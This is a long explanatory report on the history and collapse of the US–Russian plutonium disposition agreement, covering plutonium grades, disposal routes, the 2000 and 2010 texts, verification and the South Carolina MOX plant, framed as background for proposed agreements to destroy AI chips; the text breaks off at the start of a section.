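# The collapse of the US–Russian plutonium disposition agreement and what it suggests about agreed destruction of AI chips

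## Surplus weapons plutonium and the ways to dispose of it

In 2000 the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium that their nuclear arsenals no longer needed. The United States abandoned the factory it was building for the job after large cost overruns. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 and denounced it by law in October 2025, when most of the material on both sides was still in storage. Some researchers now propose that the United States and China agree to destroy part of their AI chips. Those governments would face a similar task, since both would have to give up something valuable in parallel and each would want proof that the other had done its share. AI chips are processors built for training and running large AI models, such as the graphics processors in data centres, and compute is the processing capacity they provide.

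The 2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement (PMDA) came out of the disarmament that followed the Cold War, when both governments were retiring thousands of warheads and had no settled plan for the plutonium inside them. According to the American Nuclear Society, a professional body for nuclear engineers and scientists, the agreement's original purpose was to keep Russia's surplus from being stolen or diverted. Another risk was that one of the two governments might someday put its own plutonium back into weapons. "Disposition" means putting surplus plutonium into a form or place from which it is hard to return to weapons. This is a more modest aim than destruction because of the properties of plutonium itself.

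### Plutonium, its grades and the size of a warhead

Plutonium is a metal that barely occurs in nature and is made in reactors. When an atom of uranium-238, the common form of uranium, absorbs a neutron, it turns within days into plutonium-239 (Pu-239), which can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the Pu-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes Pu-240. Pu-240 splits spontaneously and releases neutrons, which can set off a weapon too early and spoil the explosion. A state that wants bomb material therefore takes its fuel out early. *Global Stocks of Separated Plutonium* (von Hippel and Takubo, 2020) puts the limit at about nine months in an ordinary power reactor, where fuel typically stays for four and a half years to make electricity. Chemical plants then dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium, which is called reprocessing.

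Plutonium is graded by its share of the isotope Pu-240. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) defines weapons-grade plutonium as less than 7% Pu-240, fuel-grade as 7% to just under 19%, and reactor-grade as 19% or more. Plutonium from a modern power reactor is typically about a quarter Pu-240 and only about half Pu-239.

Experts disagree about how much protection a high Pu-240 share offers. A US National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (1994) that plutonium of virtually any isotopic mix can make a nuclear weapon. It judged that even a design as simple as the Nagasaki bomb, loaded with reactor-grade plutonium, would yield at least one or two kilotons. Some engineers think the heat and stray neutrons would prevent all but the most skilled builders from making such a weapon,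 and no state is publicly known to have based an arsenal on reactor-grade plutonium. The committee, however, considered the grade much less important than whether the plutonium had been separated from used fuel.

A warhead needs only a few kilograms of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, assumes 8 kg for a first bomb, while advanced programmes can use as little as 3.5 kg, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Von Hippel and Takubo estimated an average of about 3 kg per warhead by comparing declassified US figures for plutonium and for warheads up to the mid-1960s, when nearly all available plutonium went straight into weapons.

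The number of warheads that 34 tonnes could make depends on how much plutonium each is assumed to contain. At 8 kg each it is 4,250, at 4 kg it is 8,500 and at 3 kg it is about 11,300. The figure most often quoted is 17,000, which the State Department published in 2010 when the two countries signed an amended version of the agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S. Sign Plutonium Disposition Pact* makes clear that this figure covers both countries' plutonium, 68 tonnes in total. It therefore works out at 4 kg per weapon. It is easy to misread as the figure for one country because press accounts, such as PBS's, gave it directly after the 34 tonnes. Official US figures have also been inconsistent. Samuel Bodman, then energy secretary, said in 2007 that 9 tonnes would make more than 1,000 weapons, as reported in *U.S. says it will discard some plutonium* (2007). That allows up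 to 9 kg per weapon, and at 9 kg each, 34 tonnes would make only about 3,800.

### What the two countries hold

Neither government publishes a full current account of its plutonium. The best public estimates come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts. On its *Countries* page for the United States, the panel starts with the last official inventory, 95.4 tonnes on 30 September 2009. It then subtracts 0.8 tonnes since buried as waste, 0.2 tonnes lost to radioactive decay and 7 tonnes in irradiated fuel, and adds 0.4 tonnes received from abroad. Its *Countries* page for Russia relies much more on estimates. The panel's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) has the most recent figures for what each side has kept for weapons and what it has set aside. *Disposition of Excess Russian Weapon HEU and Plutonium* (2012), from the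 UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, covers Russia's weapons-grade stock and what Moscow had declared surplus.

| | United States | Russia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium of all grades | 87.8 t (start of 2025) | about 193 t (start of 2024) | International Panel on Fissile Materials |
| In weapons or available for them | 38.4 t (start of 2025) | about 88 t (start of 2025) | International Panel on Fissile Materials |
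| Civilian, or under a pledge against weapons use | 49.4 t (start of 2025) | about 106 t (start of 2025) | International Panel on Fissile Materials |
| Weapons-grade, surplus included | 81.3 t (September 2009) | 127 ± 8 t (end of 2011) | U.S. Department of Energy; UNIDIR |
| Weapons-grade declared surplus | 47.2 t (38.2 t in the 1994 accounts, 9 t more in 2007) | "up to" 50 t (1990s) | U.S. Department of Energy; UNIDIR |
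| Promised for disposition under the agreement | 34 t (2000) | 34 t (2000) | von Hippel and Takubo |

Russia's 106 tonnes of plutonium consist of 66.1 tonnes from civilian power reactors, 25 tonnes taken from weapons and pledged under the disposition agreement, and 15 tonnes that a separate 1997 agreement with the United States bars from military use. (The panel gives the total as 116.1 tonnes, apparently by mistake.) The other 9 of the 34 tonnes that Russia pledged under the disposition agreement are presumably among the 15.

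The agreement's preamble, printed in *Treaties and Other International Acts Series 11-713.1*, cites a September 1998 statement in which the two presidents affirmed their intention to remove about 50 tonnes of plutonium each from their weapons programmes. Russia firmly committed to only 34 tonnes, which UNIDIR put at a quarter of the country's weapons-grade stock.

Pledging plutonium for disposal also does little to change its physical form. The United States declared its 49.4 tonnes to the IAEA as civilian plutonium at the end of 2024. According to the panel's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), 4.6 tonnes of that was in reactor fuel, and most of the rest is believed to still be in the form of weapon components.

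Either country could have disposed of its full 34 tonnes under the agreement and still had enough plutonium for a much larger arsenal than it has now. At 4 kg per warhead, the 38.4 tonnes that the United States retains would supply 9,600 weapons, and it had about 5,200 in January 2025, including those awaiting dismantlement. The 88 tonnes that Russia retains would supply 22,000, compared with an estimated 5,460 warheads in its arsenal. Disposition could put material out of reach of thieves and make a return to Cold War numbers somewhat harder, but it could not by itself cap either arsenal. The 1994 committee thought a Russian breakout (renouncing the arms reductions and rebuilding a larger arsenal) unlikely in the near term, partly because Russia would keep so many weapons anyway.

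### Why plutonium cannot simply be destroyed

Melting or crushing a warhead's plutonium core ruins it, but all the plutonium remains and can be recovered chemically. Pu-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so waiting for it to decay is not practical. The only practical way to eliminate the plutonium is to fission it in a reactor, and one pass leaves much of it behind. Even the advanced designs that a National Academy of Sciences committee examined would have consumed only 50 to 80% without reprocessing. Recycling the material through reactors repeatedly could in principle eliminate nearly all of it, but the committee estimated that doing this for the world's plutonium would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and take many decades or even centuries.

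Highly enriched uranium, the other bomb material, is easier to dispose of than plutonium. It can be blended with ordinary uranium to make power-station fuel that cannot explode, and turning it back requires enrichment technology that few countries have. Plutonium has no harmless isotope to blend in. It can be mixed with other elements, but separating it from them takes only what the committee called "straightforward chemical processing".

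The committee also considered launching the plutonium into space, diluting it in the ocean, burying it under the seabed and blowing it up in underground nuclear explosions. It rejected all of these because of cost, delay, environmental harm, conflict with treaties or the chance that someone could retrieve the material. Keeping the plutonium under guard indefinitely was feasible and initially cheap. The objection was that the safety of a store depends entirely on political arrangements, which can change much faster than plutonium decays.

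### The spent fuel standard

If the plutonium cannot be eliminated, disposing of it requires deciding how hard it should be to recover. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the first President Bush, requested the study that led to the 1994 report. He did so in 1992, after the committee briefed him on its talks with Russian scientists. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky led the work. In the report, the committee called the surplus a "clear and present danger" and proposed the spent fuel standard, which shaped the later negotiations. Under this standard, disposition should leave weapons plutonium about as hard to use in weapons as the plutonium in used fuel from commercial reactors.

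By the end of 2013, used power-reactor fuel around the world held about 2,000 tonnes of plutonium, by von Hippel and Takubo's count. Once the 68 tonnes of American and Russian surplus was no easier to get at than the plutonium in that fuel, it would add only about 3% to an existing problem. Spending more to make the surplus even less accessible would be pointless unless governments did the same for the 2,000 tonnes. But any surplus that fell short of the standard would need special guarding forever.

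The plutonium in used fuel is hard to exploit because the fuel is so radioactive that people need heavy shielding and remote equipment to handle it, and because there is only about one part plutonium to a hundred parts uranium. The radioactivity fades over the decades, so the committee treated the standard as a stage and wanted further steps later for all plutonium, civilian and military.

The standard also does not protect equally against everyone. Used fuel would be nearly useless to a terrorist group, but the United States and Russia both know how to reprocess it. For them, the barriers are time, expense and the risk that the other side notices.

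The word "about" also left room for argument. A later National Academy of Sciences panel applied the test to particular waste forms in *Spent-Fuel Standard for Disposition of Excess Weapon Plutonium* (2000), but it had no single threshold to measure them against. For some forms, the panel judged how well the whole object would resist an attack and weighed the result together with the properties of the contents.

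### Three routes

The 1994 committee found that the two most promising routes were to make the plutonium into reactor fuel or to mix it into glass. It thought burial in very deep boreholes might prove as good after more study. The United States later turned to diluting and burying the plutonium, which had not been among the leading candidates.

**MOX fuel.** To make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a plant converts plutonium metal from warheads into oxide, blends it with uranium oxide, and presses the mixture into pellets for fuel rods. The rods then spend several years in a power reactor, which splits part of the plutonium and raises the Pu-240 share of the rest well above the weapons-grade limit. Neither of the other two routes changes the isotopes. The used fuel is intensely radioactive, and the remaining plutonium is chemically bound up with uranium and waste products in heavy assemblies that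 stay in guarded storage.

Using the plutonium as MOX fuel is also slow. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that it would take about ten years to start and another 20 to 40 to finish. One reactor running entirely on MOX could use 50 tonnes in 30 years. Electricity sales would not cover the cost, because the fuel is expensive to make even if the plutonium is free. The committee expected 50 tonnes to require a subsidy of between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars. Until the fuel has been in the reactor, the process also increases the risk of theft, because the plutonium must leave the vault and travel by road and through factories. The committee wanted security throughout the process to be as close as practicable to that for intact warheads.

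**Immobilisation** puts the plutonium into glass or ceramic, together with the highly radioactive waste left over from making it. In the "can-in-canister" version, small cans of immobilised plutonium stand inside a large steel canister, and operators pour molten radioactive glass around them. A thief would have to cope with the radiation, move the heavy canister and chemically extract the plutonium from the glass. Once the canisters were buried in a deep repository, the thief would also have to get them out. The committee likened the radiation barrier to that of used fuel a few decades old. It also thought the mixing would be easier to safeguard than MOX manufacture.

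However, disposal of this kind does not change the plutonium's isotopic composition, so anyone who recovered the plutonium would have weapons-grade material ready for existing warhead designs. Russian officials had rejected this kind of disposal by 1994 for a different reason. They considered the plutonium a valuable asset and preferred to store it until they could burn it in a new generation of fast reactors. The committee disliked this plan because nobody could say when the burning would begin.

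**Dilution and burial.** Workers blend plutonium oxide with an inert material whose composition is secret, and the mixture then counts as waste. Trucks take it to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in salt beds more than 600 metres under New Mexico. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Energy's Plans for Disposal of Surplus Plutonium* (2020) assessed a plan to treat 34 tonnes this way, and possibly 48.2 tonnes. The Department of Energy had already sent residues containing 3.5 tonnes of plutonium to the same repository while cleaning up Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant in Colorado.

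Dilution is simpler than the other two routes because it needs no reactor and no highly radioactive waste, but it also lacks two of their barriers, since it leaves the isotopes unchanged and adds no strong radiation to keep people away. Recovery is still hard because of the depth of the mine, the guards and the blending, which planners intended to leave the plutonium "not recoverable without extensive reprocessing". These are serious obstacles for a thief but weaker ones for the United States, which owns the mine, employs the guards and knows what is in the mixture. The United States and Russia came to disagree over whether such a method could satisfy the agreement.

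## 1994 to 2011: how the agreement was written and rewritten

The plutonium agreement grew out of American worry about the security of plutonium stored in Russia. The Soviet state, which had paid and disciplined the guards at its nuclear sites, broke up in 1991, while the dismantling of warheads kept adding to the plutonium held there. In 1994 the National Academy of Sciences therefore listed as its first recommendation an urgent programme to improve nuclear security and accounting in Russia, and reports of thefts soon made this seem more pressing.

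The United States could help secure Russia's plutonium by paying for locks and guards. Disposal was harder to arrange this way, because Russia would have been giving up plutonium while the United States kept all of its own. Over the next four years, the two governments turned the American concern into a mutual promise to dispose of plutonium.

### From joint studies to a signature

On 1 March 1995, President Clinton announced that the United States would remove 200 tonnes of fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) from its stockpile and never use it in weapons again. That October, at a meeting in Hyde Park, New York, Russian President Boris Yeltsin proposed a joint scientific study. According to the American Physical Society, his proposal led to an independent commission of Russian and American scientists, co-chaired by the physicists John Holdren and Evgeniy Velikhov.

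The *Interim Report* (1996) of the US-Russian Independent Scientific Commission on Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium singled out two routes to the spent fuel standard: MOX fuel for existing power reactors, and immobilisation in glass. The US Energy Department adopted both in December 1996 as a "dual-track" strategy. The commission based its final report on the same strategy, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Independent Scientific Panel Advocates Dual Strategy for Plutonium Disposal* (1997).

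Yeltsin told the IAEA's General Conference in September 1997 that Russia would remove up to 50 tonnes of plutonium from its military programmes. In July 1998 Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Sergei Kiriyenko signed a five-year agreement on joint technical research. On 2 September 1998 Clinton and Yeltsin signed a statement of principles in Moscow that set a goal of about 50 tonnes from each side. The two countries' disarmament ambassadors circulated the text to other governments in *Letter Dated 14 September 1998* (Sidorov and Grey, 1998).

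According to the White House's *Plutonium Disposition Statement* (1998), the plan was meant to make the recent cuts in nuclear weapons irreversible and to keep the plutonium away from terrorists and from third countries that wanted a bomb. This American summary said the plutonium would go into "existing civil nuclear reactors", but the presidents' own statement also allowed for reactors that might enter service while the cooperation lasted. Russia had the unfinished BN-800 in mind, and twelve years later that reactor became the centre of the Russian programme.

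The presidents left the financing for later and told their officials to finish a binding agreement by the end of 1998. Yevgeny Adamov, Russia's atomic power minister, was less confident about the pace. Under the July agreement Russia had expected two years to prepare plutonium for processing, and Adamov said that "the political situation is developing more swiftly than the technological" (*Russia and US agree on plutonium*, Nuclear Engineering International). In January 1998 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had already published a report on the uncertainties, *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety*.

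The negotiators missed their deadline by about a year and a half. Clinton and the new Russian president, Vladimir Putin, announced the completed agreement on 4 June 2000, in a joint statement reproduced in the Public Papers of the Presidents (2000). Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov signed for Russia in Moscow on 29 August, and Gore signed in Washington on 1 September. By then the amount of plutonium to be disposed of had fallen from 50 tonnes to 34.

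Russia still regarded plutonium as fuel, while the United States mainly wanted it out of reach. A joint statement that accompanied the agreement reflects this difference. The United States declared that it would not separate any new weapons-grade plutonium for any purpose. Russia ruled out doing so for weapons, but for civil use it promised only to hold off "unless and until justified for civil power production purposes".

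Immobilisation suited only the United States, but burning the plutonium in reactors suited both governments, since Russia would get its electricity and the United States would get used fuel that met the standard.

### What the 2000 text required

The State Department's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2000) contains the full text and annexes. Article II obliged each country to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium that it had withdrawn from its weapons programme and declared in an annex. The agreement defined weapons-grade plutonium as having no more than one part Pu-240 to ten parts Pu-239, or about 9% Pu-240, which is looser than the US Energy Department's limit of 7%.

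The looser limit allowed each country to blend in other plutonium, up to 12% of the weight of the declared material, partly to hide the exact composition of its weapons plutonium. The added plutonium did not count towards the 34 tonnes.

Under the annex, the United States would turn 25.57 tonnes into reactor fuel and immobilise 8.43 tonnes, mostly oxide and impure metal. Russia would turn all of its 34 tonnes into fuel, with 25 tonnes coming from weapon components and 9 tonnes from the oxide already covered by the 1997 agreement. Both countries could use light-water reactors, the water-cooled kind found in most nuclear power stations. Russia could also use two fast reactors, the BN-600 and a small research reactor called BOR-60.

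Each country was to "seek to begin" operating its plants by 31 December 2007 and to dispose of at least 2 tonnes a year. At that rate 34 tonnes would take 17 years, so a programme that started on time would have finished at the end of 2024. The governments also agreed to draw up a plan for at least doubling the rate. Both countries had just over seven years from signature to design, build and open the plants, and neither had built plants of this kind for weapons plutonium before.

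Another annex turned the spent fuel standard into numbers that an inspector could check. Used fuel from a light-water reactor counted if it met three conditions:

- each assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) carried an identifier marking it as made from the declared plutonium;
- the fuel had produced at least 20,000 megawatt-days of heat per tonne, well below what ordinary power-station fuel reaches;
- thirty years after the end of irradiation, the assembly would still give off at least 1 sievert an hour at a distance of one metre, which would probably kill an unshielded person within several hours.

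Immobilised plutonium had to meet the same radiation limit, with no more than 30 kg in a canister. Neither country could count any plutonium as disposed of until the other had confirmed that the material met the criteria.

The Clinton administration estimated that the Russian programme would cost about $1.75 billion and the American one about $4 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fissile Material Disposition News*. The United States promised Russia up to $200 million, about 11% of the Russian cost, with $70 million for design and $130 million for construction. Other countries were to provide most of the rest under a multilateral agreement, which the two governments hoped to conclude within a year of the disposition agreement's entry into force.

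Nearly everything else depended on that second agreement. Until donors signed it, "neither Party shall be obligated to construct, modify or operate facilities", so a shortage of money for Russia also released the United States from its duty to build. If donors signed and later withdrew, Russia could suspend the affected work on fourteen days' notice, and the United States could suspend its own work in proportion. Even with donors, each country's activities remained "subject to the availability of appropriated funds", which for the United States meant a yearly vote in Congress.

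**Monitoring.** Each country had the right to inspect the other's plants. Inspections would begin when plutonium arrived at a conversion plant, which turns metal into oxide, or at a fuel or immobilisation plant if it went there first. Because the metal's exact composition could be secret, inspectors would take sensitive measurements through an "information barrier", equipment that shows whether an item passes a test without revealing the readings. The two governments would also ask the IAEA to verify later stages. They still had to negotiate the detailed procedures, and hoped to finish doing so by December 2002.

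The agreement banned using the plutonium in weapons only "once received at any disposition facility". From then on the ban was permanent, even if the agreement ended. Plutonium still in its original store was subject only to the general duty to dispose of it. This became important later because most of the 68 tonnes never reached a disposition facility.

The agreement would end when each country had disposed of its 34 tonnes, or earlier if both consented in writing, and neither could leave by giving notice.

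### The clause on other methods

Article III allowed the plutonium to be irradiated in reactors, immobilised, or disposed of by "any other methods that may be agreed by the Parties in writing". The two countries later quarrelled over this last clause, before Russia suspended the agreement in 2016.

The wording gave each government a veto over any new method. The agreement set no deadline for answering a proposal and gave no list of acceptable reasons for refusing one. Questions of interpretation went to a Joint Consultative Commission, which had to meet within 21 days of a request but decided only by consensus. The agreement provided for arbitration only in intellectual property disputes, and only if both sides consented.

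In 2010 the negotiators removed immobilisation from the approved disposition methods, leaving irradiation in reactors and, as before, any other methods agreed in writing. This brought the text into line with both countries' plans, since neither still intended to immobilise any plutonium. It also left the United States with no approved alternative to reactor fuel if its MOX plant failed.

The 2010 text made it much easier to change plants than to change disposal methods. To switch plants, a country only had to give 90 days' notice, supply a detailed plan for meeting its obligations, and repay any money the other side had put into the abandoned plant. The United States could therefore have moved MOX production to another factory without Russian permission, but it needed that permission to stop making reactor fuel.

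### Why nothing started

The Bush administration gave up immobilisation in January 2002. After a review, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham chose to turn all 34 tonnes of American plutonium into MOX fuel, which he called "workable, technologically possible, and affordable" in an announcement archived by the Acronym Institute. The change saved the cost of one plant and brought the American programme closer to what Russia had always preferred. But it also made the programme depend on a single factory in South Carolina, whose costs later rose out of control.

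Work in Russia stopped because of a dispute over liability. The 2000 negotiators had not settled who would pay the victims if an American contractor helped to build a plant in Russia and an accident followed. Until a separate liability agreement entered into force, the annex on assistance limited American aid to "appropriate pre-construction design work", and Russia could not use even those designs.

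American officials wanted to reuse the liability terms of a 1992 agreement that covered Pentagon projects for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Those terms made Russia responsible for any nuclear accident at its facilities, even one caused deliberately, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia, which had never ratified the 1992 agreement, refused to accept such broad liability again. Washington then let the 1998 research agreement expire in July 2003 because it did not protect US officials and contractors well enough, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Plutonium disposition agreement lapses*.

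The negotiators reached a compromise by the end of 2005. Digges (2006), writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, reported that the State Department did not disclose this until the following September. The two governments signed it on 15 September 2006. Under the *Protocol to the Agreement*, Russia would bring no claims against the United States or its contractors for damage arising from the work, and would defend and compensate them if anyone else sued over a nuclear accident in Russia.

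Under this narrow exception, if Russia believed that an American employee had caused harm on purpose, it had to notify Washington and identify the person. If the two sides could not reach an understanding within 90 days, that employee lost the protection, but the employee's government and company kept it. The clause ended three years of deadlock, but the protocol did not take effect until 2011, when both countries had completed their domestic procedures.

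The liability issue appeared to be settled, but other obstacles remained. In Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Liability protocol signed* (2006), the analyst Pavel Podvig noted that the protocol would let the United States proceed with its own plant but would not help dispose of Russian plutonium. Russia wanted to burn its share in breeder reactors, and the United States was reluctant to pay for that.

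The donor agreement never materialised either. Its deadlines ran from the plutonium agreement's entry into force, but the two countries were applying that agreement only provisionally, so the deadlines never arrived. No rule required the governments to admit that the money was missing and decide whether to carry on.

Congress was losing patience at the same time. In 2006, David Hobson, an Ohio Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on energy spending, led the House in cutting $320 million from the US plutonium programme. He argued that Moscow had lost interest in MOX, saying "The Russians are not coming" (Arms Control Association, 2006). The Senate's appropriations committee approved the full amount. Hobson was right that Russia no longer wanted the 2000 plan, which relied largely on light-water reactors, but Russia still wanted to make plutonium fuel.

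### Fast reactors and the 2010 protocol

Russia's standard light-water reactor, the VVER-1000, runs on uranium fuel, and Russia had plenty of uranium. Burning plutonium in it would have meant paying for expensive fuel that the power stations did not need. Fast reactors fit Russia's long-term plans because they can use plutonium more fully and, if operators choose, make more of it. In a document quoted by the Arms Control Association, the State Department later conceded that the 2000 programme had "proved incompatible with Russia's nuclear energy strategy" and so was not financially viable.

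Washington accepted the change in November 2007. Under a framework described in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *U.S.-Russian agreement on plutonium disposal* (2007), Russia would start with the BN-600 in about 2012 and add the BN-800 soon afterwards. Together the two reactors could dispose of about 1.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. The BN-600 could use plutonium fuel in only a third of its core, while the BN-800's designers planned to use it in the whole core. The United States would contribute $400 million.

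The two governments put this into binding form on 13 April 2010, when Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov signed a second protocol at a nuclear security summit in Washington. The protocol replaced much of the original agreement (State Department, *Protocol Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010).

| | 2000 agreement | 2010 protocol |
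|---|---|---|
| American method | 25.57 t as reactor fuel, 8.43 t immobilised | 34 t as reactor fuel |
| Reactors in Russia | Light-water reactors, BN-600, BOR-60 | BN-600, BN-800 |
| Intended start | Plants running by the end of 2007 | Disposition from 2018 |
| Minimum rate | 2 t a year | 1.3 t a year |
| Time for 34 t at that rate | 17 years | About 26 years |
| US money for Russia | Up to $200 million, plus other donors | Up to $400 million |
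| Minimum burn-up of BN-600 fuel | 9% | 5% per assembly, 6.5% average per batch |
| First point of inspection | Conversion plant | Fuel plant |

The main objection to fast reactors was that they can produce more plutonium than they consume. The core gives off many spare neutrons, and a surrounding layer of uranium, called a blanket, can absorb them and turn into plutonium. Blanket plutonium contains very little Pu-240, which makes it excellent weapons material. A country could in principle burn its old weapons plutonium in the core while collecting new weapons plutonium from the blanket.

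The protocol required Russia to remove the whole radial blanket, the part around the sides of the core, from the BN-600 before using that reactor for disposition. Russia also had to run the BN-800 with a breeding ratio below one, so that the reactor would always consume more plutonium than it made. American officials would not help Russia build the BN-800, but they offered to help redesign its core for this purpose.

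**Reprocessing.** A country could not extract plutonium from its used disposition fuel until it had disposed of its own 34 tonnes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2010) pointed out that this only postponed reprocessing. Russia could eventually recover the plutonium left in the fuel and use it in reactors again, under monitoring and never for weapons. Russia had wanted to use the plutonium as reactor fuel from the beginning.

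The protocol also relaxed the rules for other fuel. In 2000 the governments had stated that no BN-600 fuel would be reprocessed while the agreement lasted. Russia could now reprocess uranium fuel from that reactor, and up to 30% of the plutonium fuel assemblies from the BN-800 for research, provided these contained no disposition plutonium. It could not build up new stocks of separated weapons-grade plutonium in either case.

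Used fuel had to reach a set burn-up, which in a fast reactor is the share of the fuel's heavy atoms that the reactor has split. The 2000 agreement required an average of 9% in each BN-600 assembly. The protocol lowered this to 5%, with an average of at least 6.5% across each batch that left the reactor together. For the BN-800, the protocol set these figures at 4.5% and 6%, and slightly lower during the reactor's first two or three years.

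Fast-reactor fuel is roughly a fifth plutonium, so a reactor that splits 6% of the heavy atoms leaves most of the plutonium in place. The governments' criteria required the fuel to be burned long enough and to become radioactive enough, with the radiation requirement unchanged from 2000. Irradiation would also raise the share of Pu-240 in the used fuel, but none of the criteria set a minimum for it.

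The governments lowered the minimum disposition rate from 2 tonnes a year to 1.3 because the two fast reactors could handle less than the light-water reactors in the original plan. The rate covers only declared weapons plutonium, not anything blended with it. At the minimum rate, a country that started in 2018 would need just over 26 years to dispose of its 34 tonnes, finishing in 2044. An American official expected the work to take 20 to 25 years, which implies between 1.4 and 1.7 tonnes a year. Article V called for both countries to go faster than the minimum where practicable, and a gas-cooled reactor then under joint study might have helped.

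Blending increased the amount of plutonium that Russia's reactors would have to take. The protocol assumed that Russia would add the full 12%, which brought the total to 38.08 tonnes, of which 34 would count toward the agreement.

**The 2018 start.** The protocol gives 2018 as the target start year for both countries. The American official said that US reactors could not start earlier and that the negotiators chose the same year for Russia for symmetry, but that Russia was free to start sooner. When neither country had started by April 2018, the US government judged that neither had broken the agreement, because the date was not binding, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Russia, U.S. Have Not Violated Plutonium Disposal Agreement, State Dept. Says* (2018).

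The United States capped its contribution at $400 million. Up to $300 million could go to development and construction, and at least $100 million would be paid at a fixed rate per tonne once disposition began. None of it could pay for building the BN-800. Lavrov said Russia would spend about $2.5 billion of its own, roughly six times the American share. The protocol also made the Russian programme independent of any other donors, which removed the condition that had held up construction since 2000.

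If Washington decided to withhold the American contribution and did not reverse the decision within 90 days, the protocol allowed Russia to suspend, change or end parts of its programme, expressly including the limits on breeding. The United States was therefore paying partly for restrictions on how Russia would run its reactors.

The United States paid almost none of the money, because the two sides first had to agree on the milestones Russia would meet to earn it, and they could not. The Obama administration had asked Congress for more than $100 million for the Russian work in the 2011 budget year. Horner (2012) reported in *Accord Seen Near on Verifying Disposition* that it received $25,000 that year and $1 million the next, all for spending inside the United States. Russia went ahead at its own expense. Anne Harrington, who ran the American non-proliferation programme, told a congressional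 hearing in March 2012 that the Russians were "well on track".

The funding gap that had stalled the agreement for years stopped mattering once Russia had a plan it liked. This suggests that Russia's lack of interest had held back the light-water plan as much as the lack of donor money had. Another possible explanation is that Russia could afford more, since its government was far richer in 2010 than during the 1998 negotiations.

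### The unfinished inspection system

The 2010 protocol moved the start of inspections from the conversion plant to the fuel plant, where inspectors would first see the plutonium as unclassified oxide. This made access easier to negotiate and removed the need for information barriers at the conversion plant. However, inspectors could confirm that the oxide was weapons-grade but could not watch it being made from weapon components.

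To compensate in part, the negotiators limited the total amount of Pu-240 in each country's material. The limit was 2,210 kg (6.5%) for the 34 tonnes from the United States and 3,000 kg (7.9%) for the 38.08 tonnes of blended Russian plutonium. A country that tried to substitute large amounts of ordinary reactor plutonium would exceed its limit.

The two governments wanted the IAEA to do much of this work. In a joint letter, Lavrov and Clinton asked it to take on "an important verification role" (IAEA, 2010). The agency circulated the request to its member states in September 2010. Lavrov and Clinton aimed to have the arrangements finished by the end of 2011, and *Russia Endorses Plutonium Disposition Pact* (Horner, 2011) quoted a US official in June of that year as saying there was "good progress". In March 2012 an official told Horner that the three parties should finish by December "unless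 things go awry". The main open question was how the agency would get access to sensitive sites.

As far as is publicly known, no agreement with the IAEA was completed afterward. The original text had set a 2002 deadline for the detailed bilateral procedures, but the protocol called for finishing them "as soon as possible." The 2000 text had also required written procedures before Russia began building its industrial plants, while the 2010 protocol required them only before those plants began to operate. Russia could therefore build its fuel factory before the rules for inspecting it were settled.

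After Russia suspended the agreement, the IAEA's role narrowed to monitoring American plutonium disposal under a separate arrangement, ExchangeMonitor reported at the end of 2016 (*IAEA to Monitor U.S. Plutonium Disposal, but No Talk of PMDA Resumption*).

### Whether the agreement entered into force

Most accounts say the agreement entered into force on 13 July 2011, the day Hillary Clinton and Sergei Lavrov exchanged diplomatic notes. The State Department prints that date on both the agreement and the protocols. The US government treated the deal as an executive agreement, so it needed no Senate vote. In Russia, both houses of parliament had approved it in May, and President Dmitry Medvedev had signed the ratification law on 3 June.

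The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* concludes that the agreement has never been in force. Medvedev's 2011 ratification law was to take effect ten days after official publication, but the panel found that the Russian government never published it, and concludes that the ratification therefore did not take effect. The panel sees support for this in the denunciation law of October 2025, which names the agreement and its two protocols but does not mention the ratification law.

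Publication in a newspaper might have settled the point, but the evidence for it is thin. RIA Novosti's *Medvedev approves Russian-U.S. plutonium disposal deal* (2011) cites the government daily, *Rossiiskaya Gazeta*, for the news that Medvedev had approved the deal, but this does not show that the newspaper published the official text of the law.

The panel makes a good case about Russian law. Between the two governments, however, Article XIII determined when the agreement entered into force, which was the date of the last written notice that each had completed its national procedures. Lavrov gave Russia's notice, and international law rarely lets a state escape a treaty by pointing to a fault in its own ratification. In 2025 the Russian government also argued that a fundamental change of circumstances entitled it to leave under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties,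 according to Interfax's *Putin signs law on Russia's withdrawal from plutonium disposition agreement with U.S* (2025). That would have been an odd choice for a government that thought it had never been bound. Interfax also dates the agreement's entry into force to July 2011.

Both governments had agreed to apply the 2000 text, and later the 2010 protocol, provisionally from the day of signature. The main duties therefore applied whichever account is correct, but how easily a country could leave depends on which one is. If the agreement was in force, neither side had a right to withdraw alone, whereas a state that is only applying a treaty provisionally can normally stop by notifying the other that it does not intend to join.

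## 1999 to 2020: the cost of the US plant for plutonium fuel

From 2002 the American half of the plutonium agreement depended on the MOX plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The Energy Department had been spending money on the programme since 1999. The department began construction in August 2007, expecting the plant to cost $4.8 billion and open in 2016. By the time it cancelled the project in 2018, its estimate of the construction cost had more than tripled.

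### From weapon core to fuel rod

Turning a warhead's plutonium into reactor fuel takes five steps:

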